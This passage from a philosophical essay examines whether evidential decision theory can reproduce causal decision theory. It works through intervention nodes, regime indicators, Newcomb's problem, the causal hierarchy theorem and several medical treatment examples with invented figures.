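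But she has to condition on the right variable. If she conditions only on smoking, she combines the people who chose to smoke with those the experimenter made smoke, and gets 570 cases among 1,500 smokers, a rate of 0.38. The rate among the 1,500 non-smokers is 510 / 1,500 = 0.34, so smoking again looks harmful. These two rates also depend on how many people the experimenter controls, which should not affect whether smoking is good for anyone. Adding the node helps only an agent who believes she is in one of the last two rows.

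### Where the causal assumptions are

The proof used two assumptions about the new node:

- F is independent of A's other causes.
- Every other variable depends on F only through its own parents, so once their values are known, F gives no further information about it.

In the example, the first assumption means that the lesion is equally common whatever value F takes. The second means that, among people with the same lesion status and smoking behaviour, cancer risk does not depend on whether the experimenter interfered. Both assumptions are statements about probabilities and use no causal vocabulary, but the laws of probability don't require either.

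Suppose the first one fails, and 80% of the people set to smoke have the lesion, compared with 20% of those set not to smoke. The rates in the last two rows become 0.49 and 0.22. Conditioning on F then favors abstaining, just as conditioning on smoking did in the original population.

Suppose instead that the second fails because the experimenter hands out a harsher tobacco, which adds ten percentage points to the risk of everyone who smokes it. The rate for people set to smoke becomes 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.425. This exceeds the 0.40 for people set not to smoke, so the recommendation changes. The effect of ordinary smoking is the same as before, but F = set to smoke no longer isolates it.

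The barometer example shows how much causal information these assumptions contain. We can add an intervention node, F, for the reading to each of the two networks from the first section that fit the untouched barometer equally well. In the network where pressure is the parent of the reading, F is independent of the pressure, so the probability of a storm given F = set to "low" is 0.30. In the chain from reading to pressure to storm, F affects the pressure through the reading, so the probability is 0.50.

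With the extra node, the two networks no longer encode the same distribution, and the direction of the arrow between pressure and reading now depends on whether pressure is independent of F. Anyone who knows whether it is independent already knows whether moving the needle changes the pressure. The construction restates causal knowledge as knowledge of independences, which the agent still has to acquire.

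### Regime indicators

Statisticians have used nodes of this kind for decades. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2020) credits Pearl with pioneering explicit intervention variables in 1993 and says he cannot see why Pearl largely abandoned them soon afterwards. In 1994, Glymour and Meek proposed a separate event of bringing an act about, which has the same role as these variables.

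Dawid built a general approach to causal questions on this idea. He thinks most causal inference is meant to help someone use data about other people to decide what to do. He calls F a regime indicator because each of its values labels a different "regime", or set of conditions under which data could arise. For a treatment T that a patient may or may not receive, F = 1 means that somebody administers the treatment, F = 0 that somebody withholds it, and F = ∅ that some uncontrolled source determines whether the patient receives it. The decision-maker wants to compare the first two regimes but usually has data only from the third. She can use those data only if she assumes that something stays the same across the regimes.

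The simplest such assumption is that the outcome is independent of F given T, meaning a treated patient's prospects don't depend on how she came to receive the treatment. It fails in the lesion example, where the rate of cancer is 0.49 among people who choose to smoke and 0.325 among people made to smoke by an intervention. For a problem with confounders, Dawid makes the weaker assumptions that the distribution of the confounders is the same in every regime, and that the distribution of the outcome given the treatment and the confounders is too. The proof uses the same two assumptions. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), an earlier overview of the approach, also describes the absence of confounding as a relation between regimes.

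Dawid holds that such independences are the whole causal content of his graphs. An arrow between two ordinary variables need not mean that one causes the other, since they might share a common cause. This suits the evidentialist, who then doesn't have to say what a causal arrow is. But Dawid does not eliminate causation altogether. He starts from the undefined idea of an agent who can manipulate something from outside.

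Dawid also departs from the network above by giving F no probabilities. The decision-maker chooses F, so in his view only the outcomes are random. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) makes the same point by treating the indicator as a parameter that specifies which joint distribution applies to everything else. Independence normally relates two random variables, so he uses an extended theory of conditional independence that also allows non-random variables such as F.

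The extension needs care when there are several indicators. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) shows that some steps in Dawid's proofs hold only if the possible combinations of interventions meet certain conditions. These conditions are met if the decision-maker can set or release each variable freely, but a first decision may restrict the treatments available later. Dawid's conclusions still follow if the variables in any permitted combination can be released one at a time until there is no intervention, with every combination along the way also permitted. The correction limits the proofs but leaves the basic idea intact, and it does not affect problems with a single act.

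### Modelling both worlds

A second tradition reaches the same result with two copies of the variables. In *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, Lattimore and Rohde (2019) turn a causal graph and a planned intervention into an ordinary Bayesian network in four steps:

1. Draw the original graph, to represent the system that produced the data.
2. Give each variable a parameter that stands for the unknown numbers in its table.
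3. Draw a second copy of the graph as it would be after the intervention, with the treatment fixed and all arrows into it removed.
4. Connect each parameter, except the treatment's, to the matching variable in the second copy.

Ordinary conditioning is enough to learn about the parameters from the first copy's data and then use them to predict the second copy. The causal assumption is in step 4, because sharing a parameter assumes that the intervention leaves that part of the system unchanged. *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019), a short companion piece, identifies the joint model of the worlds before and after the intervention as the key to the method.

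In an example with 850 patients, the recommended treatment depends on the graph. Overall, treatment 0 succeeds in 56% of cases and treatment 1 in 54%, but when Lattimore and Rohde divide the patients by a third variable, treatment 1 does better in both groups. If that variable influences which treatment a patient gets, the two-copy network predicts success rates of about 44% for treatment 0 and 63% for treatment 1. If the treatment influences the variable instead, the predictions are about 56% and 54%, so treatment 0 is better. The data and the rule for updating on them are the same in both cases, but the recommendations differ because the second copies of the network differ.

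Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) defend this approach most explicitly in their position paper, *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*. They respond to Pearl's claim that "we need to enrich our language with a do-operator" by arguing that special causal notation is unnecessary if we write down a joint distribution over every setting we are interested in, including the hypothetical ones. They would keep causal tools as useful shorthand for such distributions.

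Their main example is a survey of people who took aspirin for a headache. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, and their headaches also last longer. In the paper's illustrative numbers, people who took twice the dose had headaches that lasted about 55% longer on average, but assigning everyone twice the dose would halve the average duration. To derive this halving from ordinary probabilities, Mlodozeniec and colleagues add a hypothetical setting in which someone assigns the dose regardless of severity. They then make the same two assumptions as the proof, that severity has the same distribution in both settings and that a headache of a given severity responds to a given dose in the same way in both.

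The paper acknowledges that such a model can easily go wrong. Suppose the survey also recorded each person's level of prostaglandins, the substances through which aspirin works, after taking the tablet. A careless modeller might treat this level as another background variable and give it the same distribution whatever the dose. Her hypothetical setting would then block the main route by which aspirin relieves pain. To avoid this mistake, she has to know that the dose affects the prostaglandins and not the other way round. An unrecorded confounder, such as a fever that influences both the dose and the headache, would mislead her in a different way.

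Mlodozeniec and colleagues also discuss an objection from Winn, who held in 2012 that Bayesian networks cannot represent interventions in enough detail. An intervention makes a variable independent of its usual causes only while the intervention is in force, and a graph cannot mark an arrow as temporarily inactive. This is true of the network with F, whose graph keeps the arrow from the lesion to smoking even though the smoking table shows that the lesion makes no difference when F is set. But the network still gives the right probabilities, so the objection concerns what a reader can see from the graph. A second copy of the graph, drawn without the arrow, can show the independence that holds when F is set.

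One advantage of the probabilistic version is that it extends easily to acts that give only partial control. Few policies fix anyone's behaviour. In the position paper's example, a ban on cigarette advertising would make people smoke less at every level of concern for their health, but that concern would still influence how much they smoke. We can represent the ban by giving F a fourth value and adding rows for it to the smoking table. Pearl's framework can also describe such partial interventions, though the usual do(A = a) covers only those that fix the value of A.

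### What the emulation costs

The charge that emulation is expensive rests on a count of the probabilities an agent must specify. Suppose there are n yes-or-no variables, and each one may be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1. That makes 3ⁿ different regimes. In a regime that leaves k variables alone, an unrestricted distribution over them needs 2ᵏ − 1 numbers, because there are 2ᵏ combinations and their probabilities add up to 1. The number of such regimes is C(n, k) × 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose which k variables to leave alone. The total is

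Σ_k C(n, k) × 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ × (2ᵏ − 1) = 4ⁿ − 3ⁿ.

The formula gives 7 for two variables, 989,527 for ten, and more than a trillion for twenty. A causal model in which no variable has more than two parents needs at most four numbers per variable, one for each combination of the parents' values. That is at most 40 numbers for ten variables and 80 for twenty, and the same numbers cover every regime.

The gap depends on leaving the distributions unrestricted. In the lesion example, where F controls only smoking, an unrestricted agent needs 13 numbers: 7 for the people left alone, 3 for those set to smoke and 3 for those set not to smoke. The original causal model needs 7: one for the lesion, two for smoking and four for cancer. Once the agent accepts the two independences, she can calculate the 6 additional numbers from the other 7.

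In general, the new node adds no free parameters except its own probabilities, which cancel. Adding the node lengthens the table of a variable with two yes-or-no parents from 4 rows to 12, but the 8 new rows contain only zeros and ones. An agent can store them as a single instruction to copy the value of F.

An agent who specifies each regime separately therefore needs many probabilities for the emulation, and she would also need data from every regime. An agent who imposes the independences needs far fewer, but these are the assumptions a causal model makes. Defenders of causal models can fairly say that she relies on their assumptions, but not that conditional probabilities inherently take more space to store the result. Research on computational complexity supports this conclusion. According to Mlodozeniec and colleagues, Mossé, Ibeling and Icard proved in 2024 that causal questions can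 always be reduced to purely probabilistic ones, and that reasoning in the two languages is equally complex.

Another drawback of the two-copy network is that the answer can be harder to find. Lattimore and Rohde consider a treatment and an outcome with a hidden common cause, where the treatment affects the outcome only through an observed intermediate variable. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator, produces a formula for the effect that does not mention the hidden cause. In the two-copy network, the hidden cause introduces many parameters that the data can't determine. Lattimore and Rohde had to rewrite the model by hand to remove them, and they describe the resulting expression as distinctly "Pearlian". The rules of probability were enough to derive it, but it would have been hard to find without the causal method as a guide. But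 they credit the probabilistic approach with better handling of the uncertainty that comes from small samples.

### Is it still evidential decision theory?

An evidentialist can argue that her theory has not changed. If the act is "set smoking to yes", she conditions on that act and averages the utilities of the outcomes as before.

The enlarged network has a larger space of possibilities, in which F = set to a is an event, so the agent can condition on it. Hitchcock observes that do(a) is not an event in the original space, and one can condition only on events. His point explains why the agent needs the extra node, but it is not an objection to conditioning on that node.

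It is harder to say whether the event has a probability. If F has no probabilities, as Dawid holds, the ratio formula for conditional probability can't be applied, because it divides by the probability of F, and "the probability of cancer given F" only labels one member of a family of distributions. An evidentialist could avoid the problem by taking conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. Following the philosopher Alan Hájek, Vassend allows this so that his criticism of EDT doesn't depend on whether agents have probabilities for their own acts.

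If she does give F probabilities, she may learn something from her own interventions. The agent in the first section, for example, was unsure which of two causal hypotheses was true, and intervening gave her evidence for one of them. Each hypothesis on its own satisfied the two assumptions, but F was not independent of which hypothesis was true. To emulate CDT in such a case, the agent must also assume that independence. Lattimore and Rohde build it in by treating the treatment's value as a constant fixed from outside and unrelated to the unknown parameters.

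Vassend thinks that these manoeuvres empty the dispute of content. If an evidentialist may justify her probabilities in any way she likes, she needs no extra node at all. She can simply stipulate a distribution Q in which

Q(cancer | smoking) = P(cancer | do(smoking)),

and do the same for not smoking. Q is a perfectly good probability distribution, and an agent who conditions on smoking in Q will always choose as CDT recommends. Vassend assumes that no evidentialist would accept this as a solution to the smoking lesion. Many adopted EDT because they found causation suspect and wanted to keep it out of decision theory, and they would hardly have worked out the tickle defence if a stipulation had been enough. He concludes that EDT differs from CDT only if there are limits on how an evidentialist may arrive at her probabilities.

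The argument succeeds against an evidentialist who copies the numbers from a causal model and claims not to have used one. It is less effective against someone who believes the two independences because of what she knows. For example, she may have seen many trials in which a coin toss decided who received a treatment, and noticed that the tosses were uncorrelated with the patients' health before treatment. Her belief has the same content as a causal belief, but it is still a belief about what is evidence for what.

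The two theories also respond differently when the belief turns out to be false. Suppose the agent discovers that 80% of people who deliberately set themselves to smoke have the lesion, compared with 20% of those who deliberately set themselves not to. If she is an evidentialist, she has to give up the first independence, so her figures return to 0.49 and 0.22 and she abstains. If she is a causal theorist, she adds an arrow from the lesion to F, but intervening on F cuts that arrow and leaves the probability of the lesion at 0.5, so she still smokes.

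So the emulation is still EDT, with beliefs that happen to make it agree with CDT. It becomes CDT in other notation only if the agent refuses to let any evidence count against the independence of F. The position paper does not settle which description is right, because it is about how to calculate the effects of an intervention. Its conclusion that the dispute between causal and statistical approaches is mainly about words does not carry over to decision theory, where EDT and CDT can recommend different actions even to an agent who knows all the facts.

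### Newcomb's problem with an intervention node

A network for Newcomb's problem can include an intervention node, F, that sets the agent's choice. The agent's character on the previous day influenced the forecast. If F is independent of her character that day, the opaque box is equally likely to be full whichever value of F she conditions on. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, so an agent who follows EDT in this network takes both, as a causal agent does.

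Suppose the predictor can also foresee what she will do with F. Then F is connected to her character, and the first assumption fails. Conditioning on F gives the usual evidential values, so even a weak connection makes one-boxing the better choice.

The construction therefore does not determine how many boxes to take. That depends on whether the forecast is linked to F, which the agent has to decide first. If the predictor knows people's habits very well but can't tell when someone will override them, the forecast clearly isn't linked to F, and EDT and CDT both recommend that a person who overrides her habits take both boxes. But in the usual story the predictor is right about what people actually do, however carefully they deliberate. An evidentialist who believes that story has to link the forecast to F, so she takes one box.

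A causal theorist can reply that F, understood this way, is another part of the agent's psychology, and that the real intervention is on F. She can represent that intervention with a second node, G, which sets F and is independent of the agent's character. Conditioning on G again favors two-boxing. The evidentialist will ask whether the predictor can foresee G too. If it can, the evidentialist will still take one box. Adding further nodes would repeat the same exchange.

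Statisticians who use these models usually make the causal theorist's assumption without argument, because their problems don't involve predictors. Dawid uses the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and gives rain the same probability under both options because the choice presumably doesn't affect the weather. Mlodozeniec and colleagues do something similar in an example where a friend wonders how long her headache would have lasted if she had taken more aspirin. They remove the arrow from the severity of the headache to the hypothetical dose. They explain in a footnote that keeping the arrow would let a hypothetical choice of dose change one's beliefs about how severe the headache really was, which they call "somewhat paradoxical". A one-boxer makes this kind of inference when she reasons from her choice to what the predictor has already done.

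Removing the arrow makes sense for aspirin, because nobody supposes that an assigned dose reveals anything about the headache. But the language of joint distributions does not require removing the arrow in every problem. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider it an advantage that their approach can also describe "backtracking" suppositions, in which a change to the present implies a different past. The same language can therefore express both the one-boxer's network and the two-boxer's.

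## Can the right probabilities be learned from data without causal assumptions?

An agent who adds an intervention node to her network has to assume that the node is independent of the other causes of her act. In general, she can't learn such independences from data, however large the record of what people did and what happened to them. If she could, she would need no causal assumptions and could follow EDT on data alone. An example with two variables is enough to show why she can't.

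### Two models that fit the same data

Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether they exercise and what mood they are in. The numbers are invented.

| | Good mood | Low mood |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 40 | 10 |
| Don't exercise | 20 | 30 |

Let A be exercise and B be mood. In the causal model A → B, exercise improves people's mood. Half of people exercise, and 80% of those who do are in a good mood, compared with 40% of those who don't. In the model B → A, being in a good mood makes people more likely to exercise. 60% of people are in a good mood, and two thirds of them exercise, compared with a quarter of those in a low mood. Multiplying these probabilities gives the same result in both models for each of the four combinations of exercise and mood. For example, the share of people who exercise and are in a good mood is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in the first model and 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 in the second.

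The two models are observationally equivalent, which means that they give the same probability to everything one could observe without intervening. They disagree about interventions. Setting A deletes the factor for A and keeps the factor for B:

| | P(good mood \| do(exercise)) | P(good mood \| do(no exercise)) |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B → A | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If a good mood adds 10 to an agent's utility and exercising itself subtracts 1, then under the first model exercise has an expected utility of 7 and idleness 4, so a causal agent should exercise. Under the second model the expected utilities are 5 and 6, so she should stay at home. A survey of a million people would estimate the four proportions more precisely, but it would not be evidence for one model over the other.

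Recording when each event happens helps a little. If people exercise in the morning and report their mood in the evening, the evening mood can't have caused the exercise. But a good night's sleep might have caused both, and then making people exercise might still not improve their mood.

The data do set some limits. Of the 50 people who exercise, 40 are in a good mood, and they would presumably stay that way if everyone exercised. Anywhere from none to all of the other 50 might be in a good mood, so the share of all 100 people in a good mood would be between 40% and 90%. By the same reasoning, it would be between 20% and 70% if nobody exercised. These ranges overlap too much to rank the options, and even they depend on assuming that people who already exercise would feel the same if someone made them do it.

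With three or more variables, observations can rule out some graphs. In the barometer example, they count against a graph with arrows from the reading and the storm into the pressure, because the reading and the storm would then be uncorrelated until someone learned the pressure. But they can't decide between the two graphs in the first section. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, start from this limit and consider problems in which an agent learns by trying different interventions. Their method searches for the interventions that might be best on at least one of the graphs that observation leaves open, which gives the agent fewer interventions to try, though she still has to learn by trying them.

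### The causal hierarchy theorem

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) sort questions into three layers. Seeing covers what one variable tells us about another, as in P(Y | X=x). Doing covers what would happen after an intervention, as in P(Y | do(X=x)). Imagining covers what would have happened in a particular case, such as to a patient who took a drug if she had not taken it. They prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that, for almost every causal system, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the next layer open. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have total probability zero under any smooth distribution over the possible systems.

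*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states that the distribution of the observed variables never determines all the interventional distributions. The proof takes any system and constructs a second one that has the same distribution of observed variables but responds differently to some intervention. If some variable in the original affects another, the second system has a single hidden cause that sets all the variables together, with the same joint probabilities as in the original, and none of them affects any other. If no variable in the original affects another, the second system includes an effect that does not change the distribution of the observed variables.

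It may seem odd that an effect could leave no trace. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example that amounts to a population with four equally common types of patient:

| Share of patients | Takes the treatment | What happens | What would happen with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | yes | dies | dies |
| 25% | yes | recovers | recovers |
| 25% | no | dies | recovers |
| 25% | no | recovers | recovers |

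Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. An observer finds no correlation, just as she would if the treatment were useless. Yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, because the only patients the treatment would save are ones who don't take it.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows the whole distribution of observations, so larger samples don't help. It doesn't show that causal inference is hopeless, as Bareinboim and colleagues caution. Some methods recover parts of the causal graph from observations by assuming that an independence in the data reflects a missing arrow rather than effects that happen to cancel. The four types of patient violate that assumption, but many real systems may satisfy it. If the agent knows the whole graph and it contains no hidden common causes, she can compute every interventional distribution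 from observations by deleting factors. But she has to start with some assumptions. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) likewise say that their field needs assumptions beyond those for studying associations.

The theorem rules out the simplest way of applying EDT, which is to use the frequencies of outcomes among people who performed the act as one's own probabilities. Few evidentialists would defend that method. It is harder to say what an evidentialist should use instead, and whether she can describe it without referring to causes.

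### Three medical problems

The statistician Ilya Shpitser has challenged evidentialists to give one procedure that solves four medical decision problems without causal vocabulary. In each, the agent has plenty of data on past patients and must decide whether to treat a new patient, about whom she knows only that they come from the same population. A stands for the treatment and Y for death or disease.

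In the easiest problem, the data come from a randomised trial. The graph is A → Y. The risk for a treated patient is

P(Y | do(a)) = P(Y | a),

so the agent treats the new patient if fewer of the treated patients died. Nothing else is needed, because a coin toss decided who received the drug. Treated and untreated patients were alike in other respects, apart from chance differences, and any remaining difference in their death rates is due to the drug.

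In the next problem, doctors chose the treatment after looking at each patient's vital signs, C, and recorded them. The graph has arrows from C to A, from C to Y and from A to Y. Sicker patients may have received the drug more often, which would make it look dangerous. The agent should therefore compare patients with the same vital signs, and then average over the vital signs of the whole population:

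P(Y | do(a)) = Σ_c P(c) P(Y | a, c).

This is the adjustment formula. Plain conditioning would use the same terms P(Y | a, c) but weight them by P(c | a), the proportions among patients who received treatment a. The weights P(c) and P(c | a) are the causal and evidential weights from the first section, with C in place of the hypothesis K. The smoking lesion problem has the same structure if the data include the lesion.

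The formula works only if some patients of every kind received each treatment. Park and Lee describe a clinic where this condition fails because the oldest 20% of patients get treatment 0 and everyone else gets treatment 1. For one choice of numbers that their example allows, the youngest 40% of patients would recover on treatment 0, and only the youngest 30% would recover on treatment 1. Of the patients who receive treatment 1, 37.5% recover, while none of those who receive treatment 0 do. But treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, and treatment 1 would cure 30%. Recording the patients' ages would reveal the confounder but not solve the problem. No younger patient received treatment 0, so P(Y | a, c) is undefined when a is treatment 0 and c is a younger age.

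Another of the problems has a confounder that nobody recorded. Shpitser's example is an unappetising treatment that protects against stomach cancer only by introducing certain gut bacteria, W, which researchers can measure. Some hidden factor U makes people both more likely to use the treatment and more likely to get cancer. The graph is A → W → Y, with arrows from U to A and to Y. Suppose that half of the people in the study used the treatment, that 80% of them had the bacteria, and that 20% of the others did. The rates of cancer, with invented numbers, were these:

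| | With the bacteria | Without the bacteria | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the treatment | 34% | 54% | 38% |
| Didn't use it | 16% | 36% | 32% |

The overall rates suggest that the treatment does harm. The agent can't adjust for U, but she can estimate the two steps from A to W and from W to Y separately. The hidden factor does not affect the bacteria except through the treatment, so P(w | a) correctly describes the first step. In the second step, people with and without the bacteria do differ in U, but only because they differ in whether they used the treatment. Comparing people with the same A removes that difference. Averaging over A gives a cancer rate of 0.5 × 34% + 0.5 × 16% = 25% with the bacteria, and 0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 36% = 45% without them. The formula combines the two steps:

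P(Y | do(a)) = Σ_w P(w | a) Σ_a′ P(a′) P(Y | w, a′).

If everyone used the treatment, 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 45% = 29% would get cancer. If nobody did, 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 45% = 41% would, so the treatment is worth using after all. Every number on the right-hand side is an ordinary conditional probability from the study, but the agent needs the graph to know that they should be combined this way. If the treatment also caused cancer by a route other than the bacteria, the same calculation would be wrong, and the agent could not detect the error from the table.

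Even the correct graph would not have been enough if nobody had measured the bacteria. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two systems in which X affects Y and a hidden factor affects both. The systems have the same graph and distribution of observations, but the probability of Y after setting X to 1 is 0.625 in one system and 0.25 in the other.

### A treatment in two stages

The remaining problem is the most instructive because the obvious correction for confounding also fails. Shpitser based it on HIV drugs. Researchers randomly choose who gets a first dose. They later measure the patients' vital signs, which doctors use to decide who gets a second dose. The agent wants to know whether to give a new patient both doses or neither.

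In a constructed example, half of 2,000 patients received the first dose. It improves vital signs. Afterwards, 40% of those who received it had poor vital signs, compared with 60% of the rest. Doctors gave the second dose to 90% of patients with poor vital signs and to 10% of those with good ones. The second dose reduces the risk of death from 70% to 50% for patients with poor vital signs, and from 10% to 5% for patients with good ones.

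| First dose | Vital signs | Second dose | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | poor | yes | 360 | 180 |
| yes | poor | no | 40 | 28 |
| yes | good | yes | 60 | 3 |
| yes | good | no | 540 | 54 |
| no | poor | yes | 540 | 270 |
| no | poor | no | 60 | 42 |
| no | good | yes | 40 | 2 |
| no | good | no | 360 | 36 |

Both doses help everyone in the example, but the drug looks deadly if we condition on treatment alone. Of the 420 patients who received both doses, 183 (43.6%) died, compared with 78 (18.6%) of the 420 who received neither. This comparison is misleading because 360 of the patients who received both doses had poor vital signs, compared with only 60 of those who received neither.

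The adjustment formula from the observational study suggests comparing patients with the same vital signs and averaging over the overall proportions. Half of all the patients had poor vital signs, so the results are

both doses: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%

neither dose: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%.

The ranking is now right, but the estimated benefit is too small. The calculation holds the share of patients with poor vital signs at half, whatever happens at the first stage, even though the first dose saves lives by improving vital signs. The result for a patient who gets only the first dose is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%, the same as for a patient who gets nothing. An agent who relied on this method would consider the first dose useless and omit it if it had any drawback.

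The correct formula lets the vital signs respond to the first dose. Writing a₀ and a₁ for the two treatment decisions and c for the vital signs, it is

P(death | do(a₀, a₁)) = Σ_c P(c | a₀) P(death | a₀, c, a₁).

The results are

both doses: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%

neither dose: 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%.

A patient who gets only the first dose has a 34% risk of dying, and one who gets only the second has a 32% risk, so each dose is worth giving by itself.

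| Method | Both doses | Neither dose |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the treatment | 43.6% | 18.6% |
| Average over the overall rate of poor vital signs | 27.5% | 40% |
| Let the vital signs depend on the first dose | 23% | 46% |

The formula comes from deleting the two factors in the joint distribution that describe how patients in the study came to be treated. It is therefore an instance of the general rule for interventions, also called the G-computation formula, for which Bareinboim and colleagues cite a 1986 paper by James Robins.

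Shpitser's version also allows for an unrecorded factor, such as general health, that affects both the vital signs and survival. Comparing patients with the same vital signs then introduces another bias, because a patient whose vital signs are poor despite the first dose is probably in worse general health than one whose vital signs are poor without it. The correct formula still holds. Randomisation makes the first dose independent of general health, and the second dose is independent of it among patients with the same vital signs and first dose, because the doctors based their choice only on those.

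### Conditioning on one's own act

An evidentialist need not accept that her theory recommends using the figure of 43.6%, which is the death rate among patients whom other people treated twice. Her rule is to condition on her own act together with everything she knows, so she needs the probability of death given "I give the drug now, having seen these vital signs".

She can then decide one stage at a time. Suppose she is at the second stage and has just measured the patient's vital signs. If they are poor, the risk of death is 50% given a second dose and 70% given no second dose. If they are good, the risks are 5% and 10%. She gives the dose in either case. Doctors usually reserve it for sicker patients, but that no longer matters because she already knows how sick this patient is.

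At the first stage, she hasn't seen the vital signs, but she can foresee that she will give the second dose whatever they are. If she gives the first dose, her probability of a death is

P(poor) × 50% + P(good) × 5% = 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%,

and if she withholds it, 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% = 32%. She gives both doses. The figure of 23% is the one from the correct formula, and she reached it without the do-operator. If she expected the hospital's doctors to choose the second dose as they usually do, she would use the raw death rates for the first dose, which are 26.5% with it and 35% without. Those figures are also right, for a case in which someone else makes the second decision.

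She gets the same results if she has to fix the whole plan in advance. Her choice of plan then depends on the study and not on the particular patient, so it isn't evidence about that patient's health.

An example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much an agent can gain by conditioning on what she sees. A drug helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms the others. Of the patients who took it, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% if nobody did. Doctors mostly gave the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which in this population occurs only in people with the resistance. An agent who measures a new patient's blood pressure can use the example's model to work out the chances of survival. A patient with high blood pressure will certainly survive with the drug and has a 70% chance without it. For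 a patient with normal blood pressure, the chances are under 2% with the drug and about 31% without. Treating only the patients with high blood pressure would save about 47%, more than treating everyone or no one.

The evidentialist can also use the statisticians' formulas. An epidemiologist may apply the adjustment formula to find out whether a drug works, with no decision to make, and anyone can use the result in forming beliefs. On this view, causal analysis is a tool for estimating probabilities, much as geometry is. Critics say that someone who relies on it is following CDT under another name, a charge also made about intervention nodes. But an evidentialist can rely on it and still take one box in Newcomb's problem, where her act is correlated with what the box contains. In the hospital, by contrast, she has no reason to think that her act is correlated with anything about the patient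 that she hasn't already seen.

### From the records to the next patient

This reply explains why an evidential agent would not use 43.6%. It doesn't yet explain why she may use 50% for a patient with poor vital signs who gets the second dose. "I give the second dose now" appears nowhere in the records. The 50% describes patients to whom other doctors gave it, and to carry it over to her own case she has to believe three things:

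- The new patient's prospects are like those of past patients with the same history and vital signs.
- Among those past patients, a doctor's decision to give the dose or withhold it revealed nothing more about the patient's prospects.
- The drug works the same way when she gives it as when they did.

The table of deaths can't establish any of them. Of the 400 patients who received the first dose and then had poor vital signs, 360 got the second dose and 180 of those died, while 40 didn't get it and 28 of those died. Two explanations fit every number in the table. The doctors may have looked only at the vital signs, and the second dose saved lives. Or they may have withheld it from patients who seemed too weak to tolerate it, and it did nothing. In that case 208 of the 400 would have died regardless, and an agent who knew this would put the risk at 52% whether or not she gave the second dose.

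The evidential agent's knowledge of herself does not remove this uncertainty. She may be quite sure that her own decision depends only on the vital signs, so that her act will give her no further evidence about her patient. But the earlier doctors may have responded to other things, in which case their acts could have been further evidence about their patients. Christiano's argument for conditioning on all the inputs to a decision assumes that she already has the right joint distribution for her own situation. To get that distribution from the hospital's records, she has to know what the inputs to the earlier doctors' decisions were.

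A Bayesian evidentialist might hope to avoid the problem by spreading her belief over several hypotheses about how the data arose and letting the data decide between them. For two hypotheses G₁ and G₂ and data D,

P(G₁ | D) / P(G₂ | D) = [P(G₁) / P(G₂)] × [P(D | G₁) / P(D | G₂)].

If G₁ and G₂ are fully specified models that give the same probability to every observation, the last ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same however much data she collects.

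The survey about exercise shows what this means for a decision. Suppose she gives the model A → B a probability of π and B → A the rest, and believes that her own decision is unrelated to her mood beforehand. Her expected utility for exercising is

10 × (0.8π + 0.6(1 − π)) − 1 = 5 + 2π,

and for not exercising it is

10 × (0.4π + 0.6(1 − π)) = 6 − 2π.

She should exercise if π is above one quarter. No survey of the same kind will change π, so her choice depends on an opinion she had from the start.

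She can have good reasons for this opinion. She may know that the hospital required doctors to go by the vital signs alone, or that a drug which acts on a virus in one human body will probably do so in another. People rely on such knowledge whenever they learn from other people's experience, and EDT does not forbid it. But it is knowledge of how the records came about and what the drug does, which is what a causal graph would express. She can state it as a set of independences instead, as Dawid does with his regime indicators. Shpitser (2022) notes in *Comment on*, his published response to Dawid, that the approach relies on graphs, interventions and regime indicators but avoids counterfactual quantities. An evidentialist who distrusts claims about what would have happened may find this version more acceptable, though it needs the same assumptions.

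She could also run an experiment, tossing a coin to decide who gets the second dose. She could then settle whether the drug works without knowing how doctors choose. She does have to believe that the coin is unrelated to the patients' prospects, which she can check for recorded traits, such as age, but not for unrecorded ones. She also has to believe that future patients will resemble those in the trial. Both beliefs are usually much easier to defend than a belief about doctors' habits, which is why Shpitser's randomised trial needs such a simple graph.

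### What the decision rule has to supply

EDT and CDT are decision rules, which are easy to confuse with theories of inference. A decision rule specifies which option to choose, given probabilities and utilities. A theory of inference specifies how to get those probabilities from data and background knowledge, and someone who has to treat patients needs both.

Shpitser wants a procedure that someone else could follow from the data to a recommended treatment. He doesn't accept the reply that finding the right probabilities is a difficult problem for another subject. It is reasonable to demand such a procedure from anyone who gives medical advice, because an evidentialist who says only that she would use "the right distribution" has not yet told the doctor whether to use 43.6%, 27.5% or 23%.

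But a causal theorist also needs a graph that her decision rule does not supply, as evidentialists pointed out about the smoking lesion. Shpitser lists the correct graph among the assumptions of each of his solutions. If a causal theorist and an evidentialist both have that graph, and the evidentialist believes that her own decision reveals nothing further about the patient, they will use the same figures in all four problems.

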